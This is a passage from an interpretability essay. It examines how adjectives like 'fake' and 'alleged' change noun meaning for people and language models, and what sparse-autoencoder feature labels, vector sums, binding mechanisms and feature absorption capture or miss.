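The privative adjectives gave a stranger result. People judged that "ID" rules out "fake ID", but also that "fake ID" implies "ID". These judgments can't both be right if the two extensions are disjoint, because then nothing is both an ID and a fake ID, and each term should rule out the other.

Pavlick and Callison-Burch suggest that the contradiction comes from what people expect of speakers. Someone who knows that an ID is fake ought to mention it, so a listener who hears only "ID" assumes it is real. They did not test this explanation, but it fits well with Partee's view that "gun" can cover fake guns even though people normally take the word alone to mean real guns.

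Even the same adjective gave different results with different nouns. Readers accepted that a man who took part in a mock debate took part in a debate, but not that a prisoner who went through a mock execution went through an execution. A mock debate contains arguments, which are most of what matters about a debate, while a mock execution lacks the death. Similarly, flawed counterfeit software that corrupts people's data is flawed software that does so, but pharmacists who deny selling counterfeit medicine are not denying that they sell medicine.

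The experiment shows that people often keep the noun when they draw a conclusion from a sentence, even if the noun may not apply according to the theory. But the researchers point out that they asked whether a statement about an alleged role is also true of a role, not whether an alleged role *is* a role. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that most alleged thieves are thieves, or that linguists have put "alleged" in the wrong class. Agreement among the readers was also only moderate.

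### Is a fake concert a concert?

*Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) describes two later sets of judgments that address category membership directly. For the larger set, people answered questions like "Is a counterfeit watch a watch?" on a five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". The questions combined 102 nouns with twelve adjectives. Six of the adjectives are traditionally considered privative or close to it: "artificial", "counterfeit", "fake", "false", "former" and "knockoff". The other six, which include "homemade", "tiny" and "useful", are traditionally considered subsective. After dropping combinations that made no sense, the researchers had 798 pairs, with about twelve ratings for each.

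The traditional classes predicted the answers only roughly. Nobody thought a counterfeit dollar bill was a dollar bill, but people generally thought a counterfeit watch was a watch. The ratings for "fake crowd" were spread widely, perhaps because some people imagined paid actors and others imagined dummies on a film set. The adjectives on the subsective side mostly fit the predictions, with some striking exceptions. For "homemade cat", which probably describes a toy, the ratings were spread evenly from "Definitely not" to "Probably yes", and nobody chose "Definitely yes".

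The smaller set tests how much of this variation comes from context. It has 28 phrases, each with two stories of about 50 words. In one story about a fake concert, a band's tax returns list huge losses from a concert that never took place. In the other, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert because the venue doesn't allow rallies. The party hires a band, and the guests enjoy the music. The fake concert is a concert only in the second story.

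Without a story, 57% of the ratings for these phrases were on the "yes" side, 30% were on the "no" side, and the rest were "Unsure". When a short story gave context, people gave the answer the writer intended about 79% of the time.

Context also affects which properties people expect a thing to keep. People find a general statement about a kind less likely to be true when the noun has a modifier, which psychologists call the "modifier effect". Someone who is sure that lemons are sour may be a little less sure about Norwegian lemons. Hampton, Passanisi and Jönsson (2010) expected this loss of confidence to be smaller for properties that are central to a kind than for properties that vary easily. The first five experiments showed no such difference, but it appeared in the sixth, where a brief context made the modified concepts more believable. A modifier can therefore make readers less sure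 of what the noun normally implies, even when the noun still applies, and the size of this effect can depend on the property.

### Can people get by with analogy?

Of the 798 pairs, 180 never occur in C4, a very large collection of web text. People still agreed about many of them, which suggests that they worked out the answers from the adjective and the noun. But they might instead have reasoned by analogy, for example that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf because a counterfeit watch is a watch and both are accessories. If this always worked, readers of feature labels could learn how "fake" behaves with a few nouns and extend the result to similar ones.

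In their 2025 study of analogy, Ross and colleagues first wrote a program that works only by analogy. It stores the human ratings for the 279 most frequent pairs. For a new pair, it finds up to five stored pairs with similar words and uses their ratings to predict how people will rate the new one. The researchers measured the error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the predicted and real distributions of ratings are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. On the pairs absent from C4, the best version of the program had an average divergence of 0.25. Chance variation among so few raters would account for only about 0.05.

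The program's definition of analogy may have been too narrow, so the researchers also tested people. They asked 143 participants questions about 96 pairs on which earlier raters had largely agreed, and told them to use an analogy if they could think of one. Participants found one 56% of the time, but nobody found one for "fake impression".

In many cases the analogies led to much the same answers as before, but for "homemade money" and "homemade currency" they led people to answers that were badly wrong. A homemade cookie is still a cookie, and the same is true of most homemade things, so the analogy suggests that homemade money is money. People who had been free to reason as they liked had mostly concluded that it isn't. That conclusion depends on knowing that money has to come from an authorized issuer and that homemade money doesn't.

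This evidence isn't conclusive. With at most twelve ratings per pair, none of the individual shifts was statistically significant, and the researchers had chosen nouns for "homemade" to make analogy difficult. Still, the program and the participants tended to have trouble with the same pairs, and it is hard to see how analogy alone could produce the original answer for "homemade money".

### Why a list of dangerous words would not work

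A reader who checks labels against a list of words such as "fake" and "alleged" will miss some cases, such as "stone lion". The human data show that this reader will also flag some labels wrongly.

A list of adjectives that cancel nouns would wrongly flag "counterfeit watch" if it included "counterfeit", since a counterfeit watch is still a watch. Without "homemade", the list would miss "homemade money", but with it, the list would wrongly flag "homemade cookie". Ross's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, which draws on this work, concludes that no particular class of adjectives is responsible for cancelling nouns. If so, a longer list wouldn't solve the problem.

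A table of adjective-noun pairs would do better, since it could treat "counterfeit watch" and "counterfeit dollar bill" differently, but "fake concert" would need two entries. Suppose that both stories about the fake concert activate a feature labelled "concerts and live music" and another labelled "inauthenticity". A concert took place in only one of the stories, but the labels are the same for both and don't indicate whether a band played.

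Even when the context is known, the answer can depend on why the reader is asking. A mock debate counts as a debate for someone who wants to know whether students practised arguing, but not for someone counting the debates that a parliament held. The same pair of labels can therefore mislead a reader with one purpose but not a reader with another, even on the same passage.

Much of this difficulty disappears on the topic reading, since both stories are about concerts and about something inauthentic. The 80% result suggests that readers can often drop a word like "alleged" without harm, because many of the conclusions they want concern only what a text is about. Dropping it does harm when they then treat the noun as a fact about the world, for example by recording that Tinner had a role.

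### How models answer these questions

People evidently use more than the class of the adjective. To test whether language models can too, Ross and colleagues gave the same questions, along with five worked examples, to models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 2 families. They recorded the answer on the scale to which each model assigned the highest probability.

The best models did about as well as people on the stories. Llama 3 70B gave the intended answer 84% of the time and Qwen 2 72B Instruct 80%, compared with 79% for people and 40% for random guessing. Smaller models often did much better on one kind of story than the other. Llama 3 8B Instruct was right about 96% of the stories in which the noun applied and only 29% of those in which it didn't, so it mostly answered "yes". Accuracy also depended on the prompt. On the stories in which the noun didn't apply, Llama 3 70B Instruct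 scored 61% with the worked examples and 86% without them.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores don't show what current models can do. A more lasting result is that almost every model did about as well on phrases absent from C4 as on common ones, so they probably hadn't memorized the answers. However, only six of the 28 phrases were absent, and C4 is a stand-in for training data that the developers haven't published.

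Without a story, there is no single right answer, so the researchers compared a model's probabilities for the five answers with the spread of human ratings. Llama 3 70B Instruct came reasonably close for about 75% of the 798 pairs. It failed completely on "homemade cat", confidently answering that a homemade cat is a cat. When the researchers had it write twelve short stories about a homemade cat and then answer the question for each one, it wrote about knitted and cardboard cats and often said that they weren't cats. The model apparently encoded the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when answering the question without a story. Overall, though, writing stories first made the match with people worse.

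The analogy program explains little about these successes and failures. On pairs absent from C4, Llama 3 70B Instruct had an average divergence of 0.17, well below the program's 0.25. The program's errors accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the model's errors. Ross and colleagues say this suggests that the model may combine the meanings of the two words, but accept that it isn't proof.

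A related test uses ordinary verbs instead of special adjectives. "Maria was building a house" doesn't imply that she built one, and if a storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on, she didn't. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the seven open-weight models tested, given no worked examples, did much worse on interruptions like this than on interrupted activities like running, where it is still true that the person ran. The models tended to answer as if the work had been finished. Someone reading the feature labels "house construction" and "storm damage" could make the same mistake, even though neither label contains a word that is likely to be on a list of problem modifiers.

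### Right answers and internal states

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave open how a model represents a fake gun internally. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the two directly, though again in older and fairly small models. They gave twelve models three tasks:

- In AddOne, the model decides whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it.
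- In PLANE, it judges inferences such as the one from "small elephant" to "small animal", which fails although every elephant is an animal.
- In CompComb, it has to recognize that "trenchcoat" is closer in meaning to "coat" than "turncoat" is.

The researchers also examined the models' activations on the questions. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the right answer from the activations at a given layer. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to the one for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat".

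The scores for the models' answers varied widely. On AddOne, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. The results from the activations were above a random baseline in all the models and varied much less between versions. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably encode how adjectives and nouns combine but don't reliably use this in their answers.

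The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE. A model would get that score by giving the same answer to every question in an evenly divided set, so the score is little evidence of what the model knows. The probe also had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples of the task, while the model had only a prompt. PLANE also assigns its correct answers by adjective class. Ross and colleagues had already criticized this approach because the same adjective can behave differently with another noun or in another context.

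Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it. It also doesn't show that any labelled feature carries the information, because a probe can combine small contributions from thousands of units. For example, a model that correctly answers "no" when asked whether a fake gun is a gun might have switched off its firearms feature by the time it processed "gun", or it might have left the feature fully active and computed the answer in later layers. In the second case, someone reading the labels would still find "references to firearms or guns".

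## What does a sum of feature directions leave out?

An SAE describes a model's activations at a token as a weighted sum of feature directions. If no sum of vectors could represent how "fake" changes the meaning of "gun", the list of active features would never contain the meaning of "fake gun", however good the labels were. The simple argument that no sum could represent this change proves less than it first appears to.

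### Can a single vector mean "fake"?

Suppose we describe each object with three numbers, which record whether it is gun-shaped, whether it fires and whether it tells the time:

$$\text{gun} = (1, 1, 0) \qquad \text{watch} = (0, 0, 1)$$

A fake gun is gun-shaped but doesn't fire, so its vector should be $(1, 0, 0)$. An imitation Rolex still tells the time, so a fake watch of this kind should stay at $(0, 0, 1)$. If "fake" is a vector that we add to the noun, it has to satisfy two equations:

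$$\text{fake} = (1,0,0) - (1,1,0) = (0,-1,0)$$

$$\text{fake} = (0,0,1) - (0,0,1) = (0,0,0)$$

No vector satisfies both. The first turns the watch into $(0,-1,1)$, and the second leaves the gun able to fire.

If we count every score at or below zero as "no", the $-1$ does no harm, because a watch that scores $-1$ for firing is correctly labeled as not firing. The vector $(0,-1,0)$ then gives the right answer for both phrases. But a toy watch with painted hands is also a fake watch, and it doesn't tell the time. A "fake" vector that covers the toy also has to cancel timekeeping, so it wrongly implies that the imitation Rolex doesn't tell the time.

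For other properties, a sum gives a wrong answer wherever we put the line between "yes" and "no", because adding "fake" always changes the score by the same number. For example, a grape is safe to swallow but a fake grape made of glass isn't, so adding "fake" has to lower the score for safety. Poison isn't safe to swallow but fake poison made of sugar is, so adding "fake" also has to raise that score.

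### The reply: use both features

The argument assumes that the sum must already look like a description of a fake gun. It needn't, as long as whatever uses the sum takes both features into account. Let $g$ be 1 if the "gun" feature is active and 0 otherwise, and let $k$ do the same for "not real". Whether the object fires is then

$$\text{fires} = \mathrm{ReLU}(g - k)$$

which is 1 for a gun and 0 for a fake gun. The harder case needs two terms. With $a$ for "grape" and $p$ for "poison",

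$$\text{safe} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(p + k - 1)$$

This gives 1 for a grape, 0 for a glass grape, 0 for poison and 1 for fake poison. So the sum contained enough information, and the mistake was to treat each feature as a separate statement about the object. This resembles Partee's account, in which "gun" covers real and fake guns until another word determines which kind is meant. People who read the labels have difficulty because neither label contains the formula.

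The reply works only if different combinations of features produce different sums. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) guarantees this by requiring the vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. He treats this requirement as a drawback, because $n$ independent vectors need at least $n$ units. An SAE dictionary usually has far more features than the model has units, so its directions can't all be independent. In practice, the sums stay distinguishable mostly because few features are active at once.

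The formulas above are also close to what a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can compute. In each layer, attention copies information between tokens, so the activations at "gun" can receive information from "fake". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then multiplies the activations by weights and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The layer adds both results to the existing activations. *Attention as Binding* (2025) similarly treats the activations as a growing sum and the MLPs as "learned, nonlinear reencodings" of it.

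A model can therefore compute that the robber's weapon is a replica and store the result as another direction. If the SAE has learned that direction, its label might be "replica weapons" and appear alongside "firearms" and "inauthenticity". A sum can include this direction because the model computes it before the addition. A layer can also add the negative of the "gun" direction, which may partly explain why some of a noun's features stop activating after an adjective. But an SAE may not have learned a feature for replica weapons, and some researchers have responded by adding terms for pairs of features to the autoencoder.

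### What no later layer can recover

A former fake senator is someone who used to pose as a senator. A fake former senator is someone who poses as a person who used to be one. If each word contributes one fixed vector, both phrases have the same sum:

$$\text{former} + \text{fake} + \text{senator} = \text{fake} + \text{former} + \text{senator}$$

Any formula applied to this sum gives the same result for both people, because its input is the same in both cases. Addition can represent "and", as Smolensky notes, because order doesn't matter for either, but for the same reason it can't represent stacked modifiers. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make the same point with a network that reverses sequences of digits. If the network stored 2, 1, 7 as a plain sum of three digits, it couldn't distinguish that sequence from 2, 7, 1.

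A sum of feature directions also leaves out binding, which is the information about which features belong to the same object. A picture of a red square and a blue triangle contains the features "red", "square", "blue" and "triangle", and so does a picture of a blue square and a red triangle. The two sums are equal, although the pictures have no object in common.

It doesn't help to record that red is a colour and square is a shape. Smolensky mentions the two-letter strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*, whose vectors can't be linearly independent if each is a sum of a first letter and a second letter. The reason is that

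$$ax + by = bx + ay$$

since both sides contain *a* and *b* in first position and *x* and *y* in second position. If we replace the first letters with colours and the second letters with shapes, this is the problem of the two pictures again. The representation has to record which colour goes with which shape, as well as which features are colours.

### Adjectives as matrices

Montague treated an adjective as a function from one noun meaning to another. Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, turned this idea into linear algebra. They represent the noun as a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the adjective as a matrix $B$, a table of weights, and compute the vector of the phrase as

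$$\mathbf{p} = B\mathbf{v}$$

For the three properties above, a suitable matrix for "fake" would be

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns the gun into $(1,0,0)$ and leaves the watch at $(0,0,1)$ because it removes only as much firing as each vector contains. Adding a fixed vector would subtract the same amount of firing from every vector.

Matrices can also move a value from one property to another, which makes their order matter. For example, applying a matrix for "fake" and then one for "former" could move a value from "is a senator" to "poses as a senator", and then to "used to pose as a senator". Applying "former" first could move the value from "is a senator" to "used to be a senator", and "fake" could then move it to "poses as a former senator", which is what "fake former senator" means.

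But a matrix gives only one result for each noun vector, so it can't represent one fake watch as telling the time and another as not, unless the context has already changed the vector for "watch".

Baroni and Zamparelli learned their matrices from about 2.8 billion words of text. Each vector records which other words a word or phrase appears with, compressed to 300 numbers. For each of 36 adjectives, they fitted a matrix that predicts the vector of a phrase such as "red cover" from the vector of its noun. They then predicted the vectors of phrases left out of the fitting and ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by their similarity to each prediction. The median rank of the phrase's actual vector was 170 with matrices, 257 when they added the adjective and noun vectors, and 448 when they used the noun's vector alone.

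The matrix method was clearly better than addition, though neither was very accurate. For 27% of the phrases, even the matrix method ranked the real vector outside the top 1,000. The paper uses "fake gun" to motivate the method, but the 36 adjectives didn't include "fake", "former" or "alleged".

*Intensionality was only alleged*, by Boleda, Baroni and colleagues, filled much of this gap. They compared 16 adjectives such as "alleged", "former", "mock" and "putative" with 16 ordinary adjectives of similar frequency, such as "white", "severe" and "ripe". They expected "alleged" to be hard to model by addition, because it is unclear what features it could contribute to every noun. Addition would represent an alleged murderer as someone with the features of murderers and of "alleged things".

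The researchers measured how closely each method's predictions matched the real vectors of 1,600 phrases, using the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

| Method | "Alleged" group | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix per adjective | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weighted addition | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Noun alone | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Matrices again did better than addition, but the type of adjective made no difference. Boleda and colleagues take this as tentative support for treating all adjectives as functions. They point out that even "black voter" suggests more than a voter who is black, such as likely political views in the United States. Neither word has these associations alone. A reader who joins the two labels with "and" will therefore miss them, even when the conjunction is true.

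They also acknowledge that their vectors may be the wrong tool for detecting the difference between the groups. I think this is probably most of the explanation, because word counts mainly capture topics.

Sentences about alleged murderers contain much the same words as sentences about murderers, whether or not anyone is guilty. "Alleged" is an ordinary adjective when labels are read as topics, and vectors of this kind can't show how it behaves when labels are read as predicates.

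### Binding before adding

Matrices deal with modifiers, but the two pictures need a way to attach each colour to its shape. Smolensky's solution is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another. He calls one vector the filler and the other the role. Let the colours be the fillers, with red $= (1,0)$ and blue $= (0,1)$, and let the shapes be the roles, with square $= (1,0)$ and triangle $= (0,1)$. The two pictures then have different sums:

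$$\text{red} \otimes \text{square} + \text{blue} \otimes \text{triangle} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{blue} \otimes \text{square} + \text{red} \otimes \text{triangle} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To find the colour of the square, we multiply the matrix by the vector for "square". The first picture gives $(1,0)$, which is red, and the second gives $(0,1)$, which is blue. This recovers the colour exactly because the role vectors are perpendicular, and a similar method works whenever they are linearly independent. The drawback is that binding two vectors of 300 numbers each produces a matrix of 90,000 numbers.

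The result is still a sum, but it causes no confusion because each colour is bound to its shape before the addition. An SAE could therefore represent the pictures correctly with one feature for "red square" and another for "blue triangle", but it would need a separate feature for every combination.

Zhang and McCoy looked for such features in language models. They examined activations at the full stop of sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", because models tend to gather information about a sentence there. A sum of bound pairs, such as "actor" with "subject", accounted for over 60% of the variance in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They also trained ordinary SAEs on these activations, without specifying which features to learn. The SAEs had features that distinguished sentences containing a given pair from those without it, scoring 94 to 98 out of 100.

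All the sentences had the same structure, so the test couldn't distinguish being the subject from coming first. It still shows that an SAE feature can specify a role as well as a word. Labeling such a feature "references to actors" omits the role, so the reader can't tell who saw whom.

### How language models bind

Real models also have a resource that a single sum lacks, because they keep separate activations for every token. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model adds a binding ID, a vector that works like a tag, to the activations of each name and each country. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. In simplified form, the activations at a country $c$ in pair $k$ are

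$$\Gamma(c, k) = \mathbf{f}(c) + \mathbf{b}(k)$$

where $\mathbf{f}(c)$ represents the country and $\mathbf{b}(k)$ is the tag.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, and used it to swap the tags on the countries in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Accuracy on questions about where each person lived fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now paired Alice with Thailand. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead of the estimated difference had almost no effect.

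The tags make binding possible using only addition at each token. But they have no obvious topic, and a labelling model that sees only excerpts may have trouble describing a feature that means "belongs with the first person mentioned". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argue in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that a search for meaningful vectors may miss relational information.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traces binding to a part of the activations that encodes the order in which things appear. But Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order is reliable only in short lists. With 20 pairs like "Ann loves pie", it explained only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour for pairs in the middle. Models also use the word in the question to find its partner, or follow a direct pointer to the answer. A description combining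 all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' predictions.

Not every network learns to bind in this way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and found that whether they developed binding IDs depended much more on the diversity of the training data than on the design of the network. Even plain MLPs showed signs of the mechanism.

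Pooling all the features active anywhere in a sentence can mislead people who read their labels, because it discards the information about which token each feature came from. Reading the features at a single token can also mislead them, because models often gather information about a whole group of tokens at its last token. In "Ann loves pie", a feature active at "pie" may be about Ann.

### Thirty-six coloured shapes

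Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested colour and shape in three models that accept both images and text. They combined six colours with six shapes and looked for a vector for each of the 36 pairs, such as "red square". They compared two main ways of finding the vectors. One was to train a probe to detect a red square in an image. The other was to average the activations from images of a single red square and subtract the overall average.

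They then tried to make the model see object B in place of object A. If $\mathbf{v}_A$ and $\mathbf{v}_B$ are the two vectors, scaled to length 1, the steering rule at every image token is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v}_A)\,\mathbf{v}_A + (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v}_A)\,\mathbf{v}_B$$

The rule removes whatever amount of A is present and adds the same amount of B. Each image also contained a third object, C, and the three objects had no colour or shape in common. Steering counted as a success only if the model reported B, stopped reporting A and still reported C. A vector that only added some blue or disrupted the whole image would fail this test.

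| Vectors | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Probe, restricted | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The probes failed almost completely at steering, although they detected the objects in new images with 98% to 99.9% accuracy. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned shortcuts that separate the images but don't match anything the model uses. A direction can therefore detect a concept almost perfectly and still be useless for producing it. SAE directions differ from probes in that training selects them for reconstructing activations, but their labels are also usually based on when they are active.

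The middle row of the table gives some support to an additive account. The researchers kept only the part of each probe vector that could be written as a colour part plus a shape part. The reduced vectors need just ten dimensions for all 36 pairs, and using them raised the success rate in every model. The averaged vectors had a similar structure, with vectors for pairs that shared a colour or a shape more alike than vectors for pairs that shared neither.

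However, the averaged vectors came from pictures of whole objects, so their success doesn't show that adding separate vectors for "red" and "square" would work. "Red square" is also an intersective phrase, so the experiment doesn't show whether addition would work for a non-intersective phrase like "fake gun".

An additive structure also brings back the problem of the two pictures, because the vectors for a red square and a blue triangle have the same sum as those for a blue square and a red triangle. The models can still separate the objects by their place in the image, but they sometimes fail. In another test, Savietto and colleagues asked the models whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present among up to 40 others. The more similar the target's vector was to another object's in the image, the more often the models were wrong. They missed purple hearts that were there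 and reported purple hearts in images that contained only objects such as purple stars and blue hearts. Someone who pools the labels "purple", "blue", "star" and "heart" over the whole image can easily make the same mistake.

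## What happens to a noun's features when an adjective is added?

If features combined as simply as the words in "yellow shovel" do, adding an adjective would keep all of the noun's features active and add new ones. Bolik and colleagues tested this with ordinary adjectives, mostly for colour, size and condition.

### Counting lost features

They put each noun into a plain sentence, such as "This is a shovel," and recorded which features were active on the noun. Then they added up to five adjectives, one at a time, and recorded the noun's features after each addition. They did this for 200 hand-assembled sequences.

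Write $S_0$ for the set of features active on the bare noun and $S_k$ for the set active on it after $k$ adjectives. The lost-feature rate is the share of the original features that are no longer active:

$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

For example, if 50 features are active on "shovel" and 20 of them are no longer active on it in "yellow shovel", the rate is 20/50, or 40%.

The rate measures whether "yellow shovel" keeps the features of "shovel", but not whether it gains those of "yellow". It also counts a barely active feature as much as the strongest one. Labels fit strong activations better than weak ones, so a reader may lose less useful information than a rate of 40% suggests.

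### An artificial case in which the sets add up

An SAE might lose features whenever two things are present at once, whatever the language model does. To check this, Bolik and colleagues used artificial activations instead of a language model's. They chose up to 100 directions in a 50-dimensional space, as close to perpendicular to one another as possible. Each direction was independently on with probability 0.2, and the activation vector was the sum of the directions that were on.

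They trained SAEs on these sums. For each pair of directions, they compared the features active on the sum with the expected features, which are those active on either direction alone. Recall (the share of expected features that were active) and precision (the share of active features that were expected) were both typically between 0.8 and 1.

In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 directions, SAEs with far too few features did badly. Scores rose sharply once an SAE had about as many features as there were directions, and sometimes before that. SAEs with enough features also did well when the directions came from a real SAE for a small Gemma model.

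So an SAE can keep a noun's features if the model adds independent directions. But real concepts aren't independent. Every shovel is a tool, for instance, and this kind of dependence can make an SAE switch off a general feature that should be active. The artificial test therefore doesn't rule out the SAE, rather than the language model, as the source of losses on real sentences.

### Ordinary adjectives, large losses

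Bolik and colleagues measured how many of a noun's features disappear when adjectives are added to it. They tested eight models, including five sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The nouns typically lost between 20% and 60% of their features. With one adjective, the losses grew from layer to layer and levelled off at about 50% in the later layers. As the number of adjectives grew to five, the share of features lost typically rose by about 20 percentage points, more slowly after the second adjective.

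Adding the first adjective usually switched off the most features. This may be partly because it also changes the noun's position and the word before it. "Shovel" is the fourth word in "This is a shovel" but the fifth in "This is a yellow shovel", where it follows an adjective instead of "a". Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that some very frequently active features track position, context or part of speech. Features like these could switch off at the noun without any change in what the model represents about shovels. We can't tell from the experiment how often this happens, because it has no comparison with a change that leaves the description alone, such as "That is a shovel".

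A top-k SAE cannot pass the test, because it keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is 50 and "yellow" brings ten new features to the noun, ten old ones have to switch off, so the rate is 20%. The GPT-2 SAEs in the study were of this type, so their design accounts for some of their losses. But the number of active features can vary from token to token in the Gemma and Mistral SAEs, and they lost features too.

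The researchers also checked whether the lost features had good labels. GPT-4o-mini described each feature and then used the description to predict which other passages would activate it. These predictions tended to be slightly worse for features that an adjective had switched off than for features that stayed on, although the scores overlapped a great deal. This is weak evidence that adjectives more often switch off features whose labels weren't very good.

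Despite the losses, sets of active features still indicate what a text is about. When Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 snippets of text by the features they shared, one group was about political conferences and another consisted of encyclopedia entries listing the different meanings of a name. The sets were much worse at reflecting how typical a thing is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the overlap between a category's features and its members' features had almost no correlation with such judgments. These results fit the topic reading of labels better than the predicate reading.

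### Where the lost features had been

To check whether a feature missing from one layer had been active in an earlier one, Bolik and colleagues applied the SAE from the layer where the feature was lost to the activations of earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, few of the features lost in early layers had been active in a previous layer, but about 60% of those lost in the middle layers had, usually on the noun itself. Someone who also read the labels in earlier layers might have found these features, though an SAE trained on one layer may not work reliably on another.

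The researchers also looked at $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i$, the number that the encoder computes for each feature before determining whether the feature is on. A clearly negative number suggests that something in the activations now opposes the feature. A number near zero suggests that too little of the feature is left to count as active. The table gives the results for features that had been active in an earlier layer.

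| Model | Lost features active earlier | Encoder's number at the noun |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | typically 50–80% at the peak, in middle layers | mostly near zero |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 40% in all layers | near zero more often than negative |
| Mistral 7B | about 80%, in the few layers tested | almost always negative |
| GPT-2 small | typically 50–80% at the peak, in middle layers | often neither |

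The GPT-2 result is probably another effect of the top-k rule. A feature in a top-k SAE can have a clearly positive value and still be turned off because $k$ other features have larger values.

In Gemma, then, most of these features faded rather than being strongly suppressed. But a layer may still have subtracted them, since subtracting just the right amount would also leave a number near zero. Features that had not been active in any earlier layer showed no simple pattern.

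### Interference

One possible cause of the losses is interference, which occurs because feature directions overlap. Suppose that the encoder's number for a "garden tools" feature is 0.3 on "shovel". The word "yellow" adds two units of its own direction, and each unit happens to lower the number for "garden tools" by 0.2. The new number is

$$0.3 + 2 \times (-0.2) = -0.1$$

and ReLU turns it into zero. The "garden tools" feature is now off, though nothing about the tool has changed.

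Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding randomly chosen feature directions to the noun's activations:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{t}\,\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{t} \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{t} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

The fraction makes the added vector as long as the original activations. With positive coefficients $\alpha_i$, the simulation produced losses as large as the real ones in some layers. But in the Gemma models the simulated losses occurred mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas the real losses increased with depth. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the simulated losses were high even with negative coefficients, although the real losses were about the same size in all the models. The researchers conclude that interference may contribute to the real losses but can't explain them by itself.

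The simulation is only a rough guide. It may exaggerate interference because it added up to 2,000 directions at once, and a single adjective surely adds fewer. Random directions may also lack the particular overlaps that adjectives have with the nouns they usually modify.

### Absorption

The information in a lost feature may have moved to another feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction.

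When the researchers removed the "short" feature's contribution, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply. But when they first took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the model was still using the first-letter information, but the SAE represented it with a feature whose label would mention only the word "short".

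Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and trace it to the penalty on feature activity in SAE training. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{s}$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The SAE can rebuild $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{s}$ with two features, each with an activation of 1, or with one feature whose direction is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{s}$. The penalties are

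$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{s} \rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but using the single feature incurs a lower sparsity penalty. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can leave the general "starts with S" feature off whenever the "short" feature is active.

An experiment with four artificial features confirmed this. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature could be on only if another was, the SAE's version of the more general feature switched off whenever the specific one was on. Absorption also appeared in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones.

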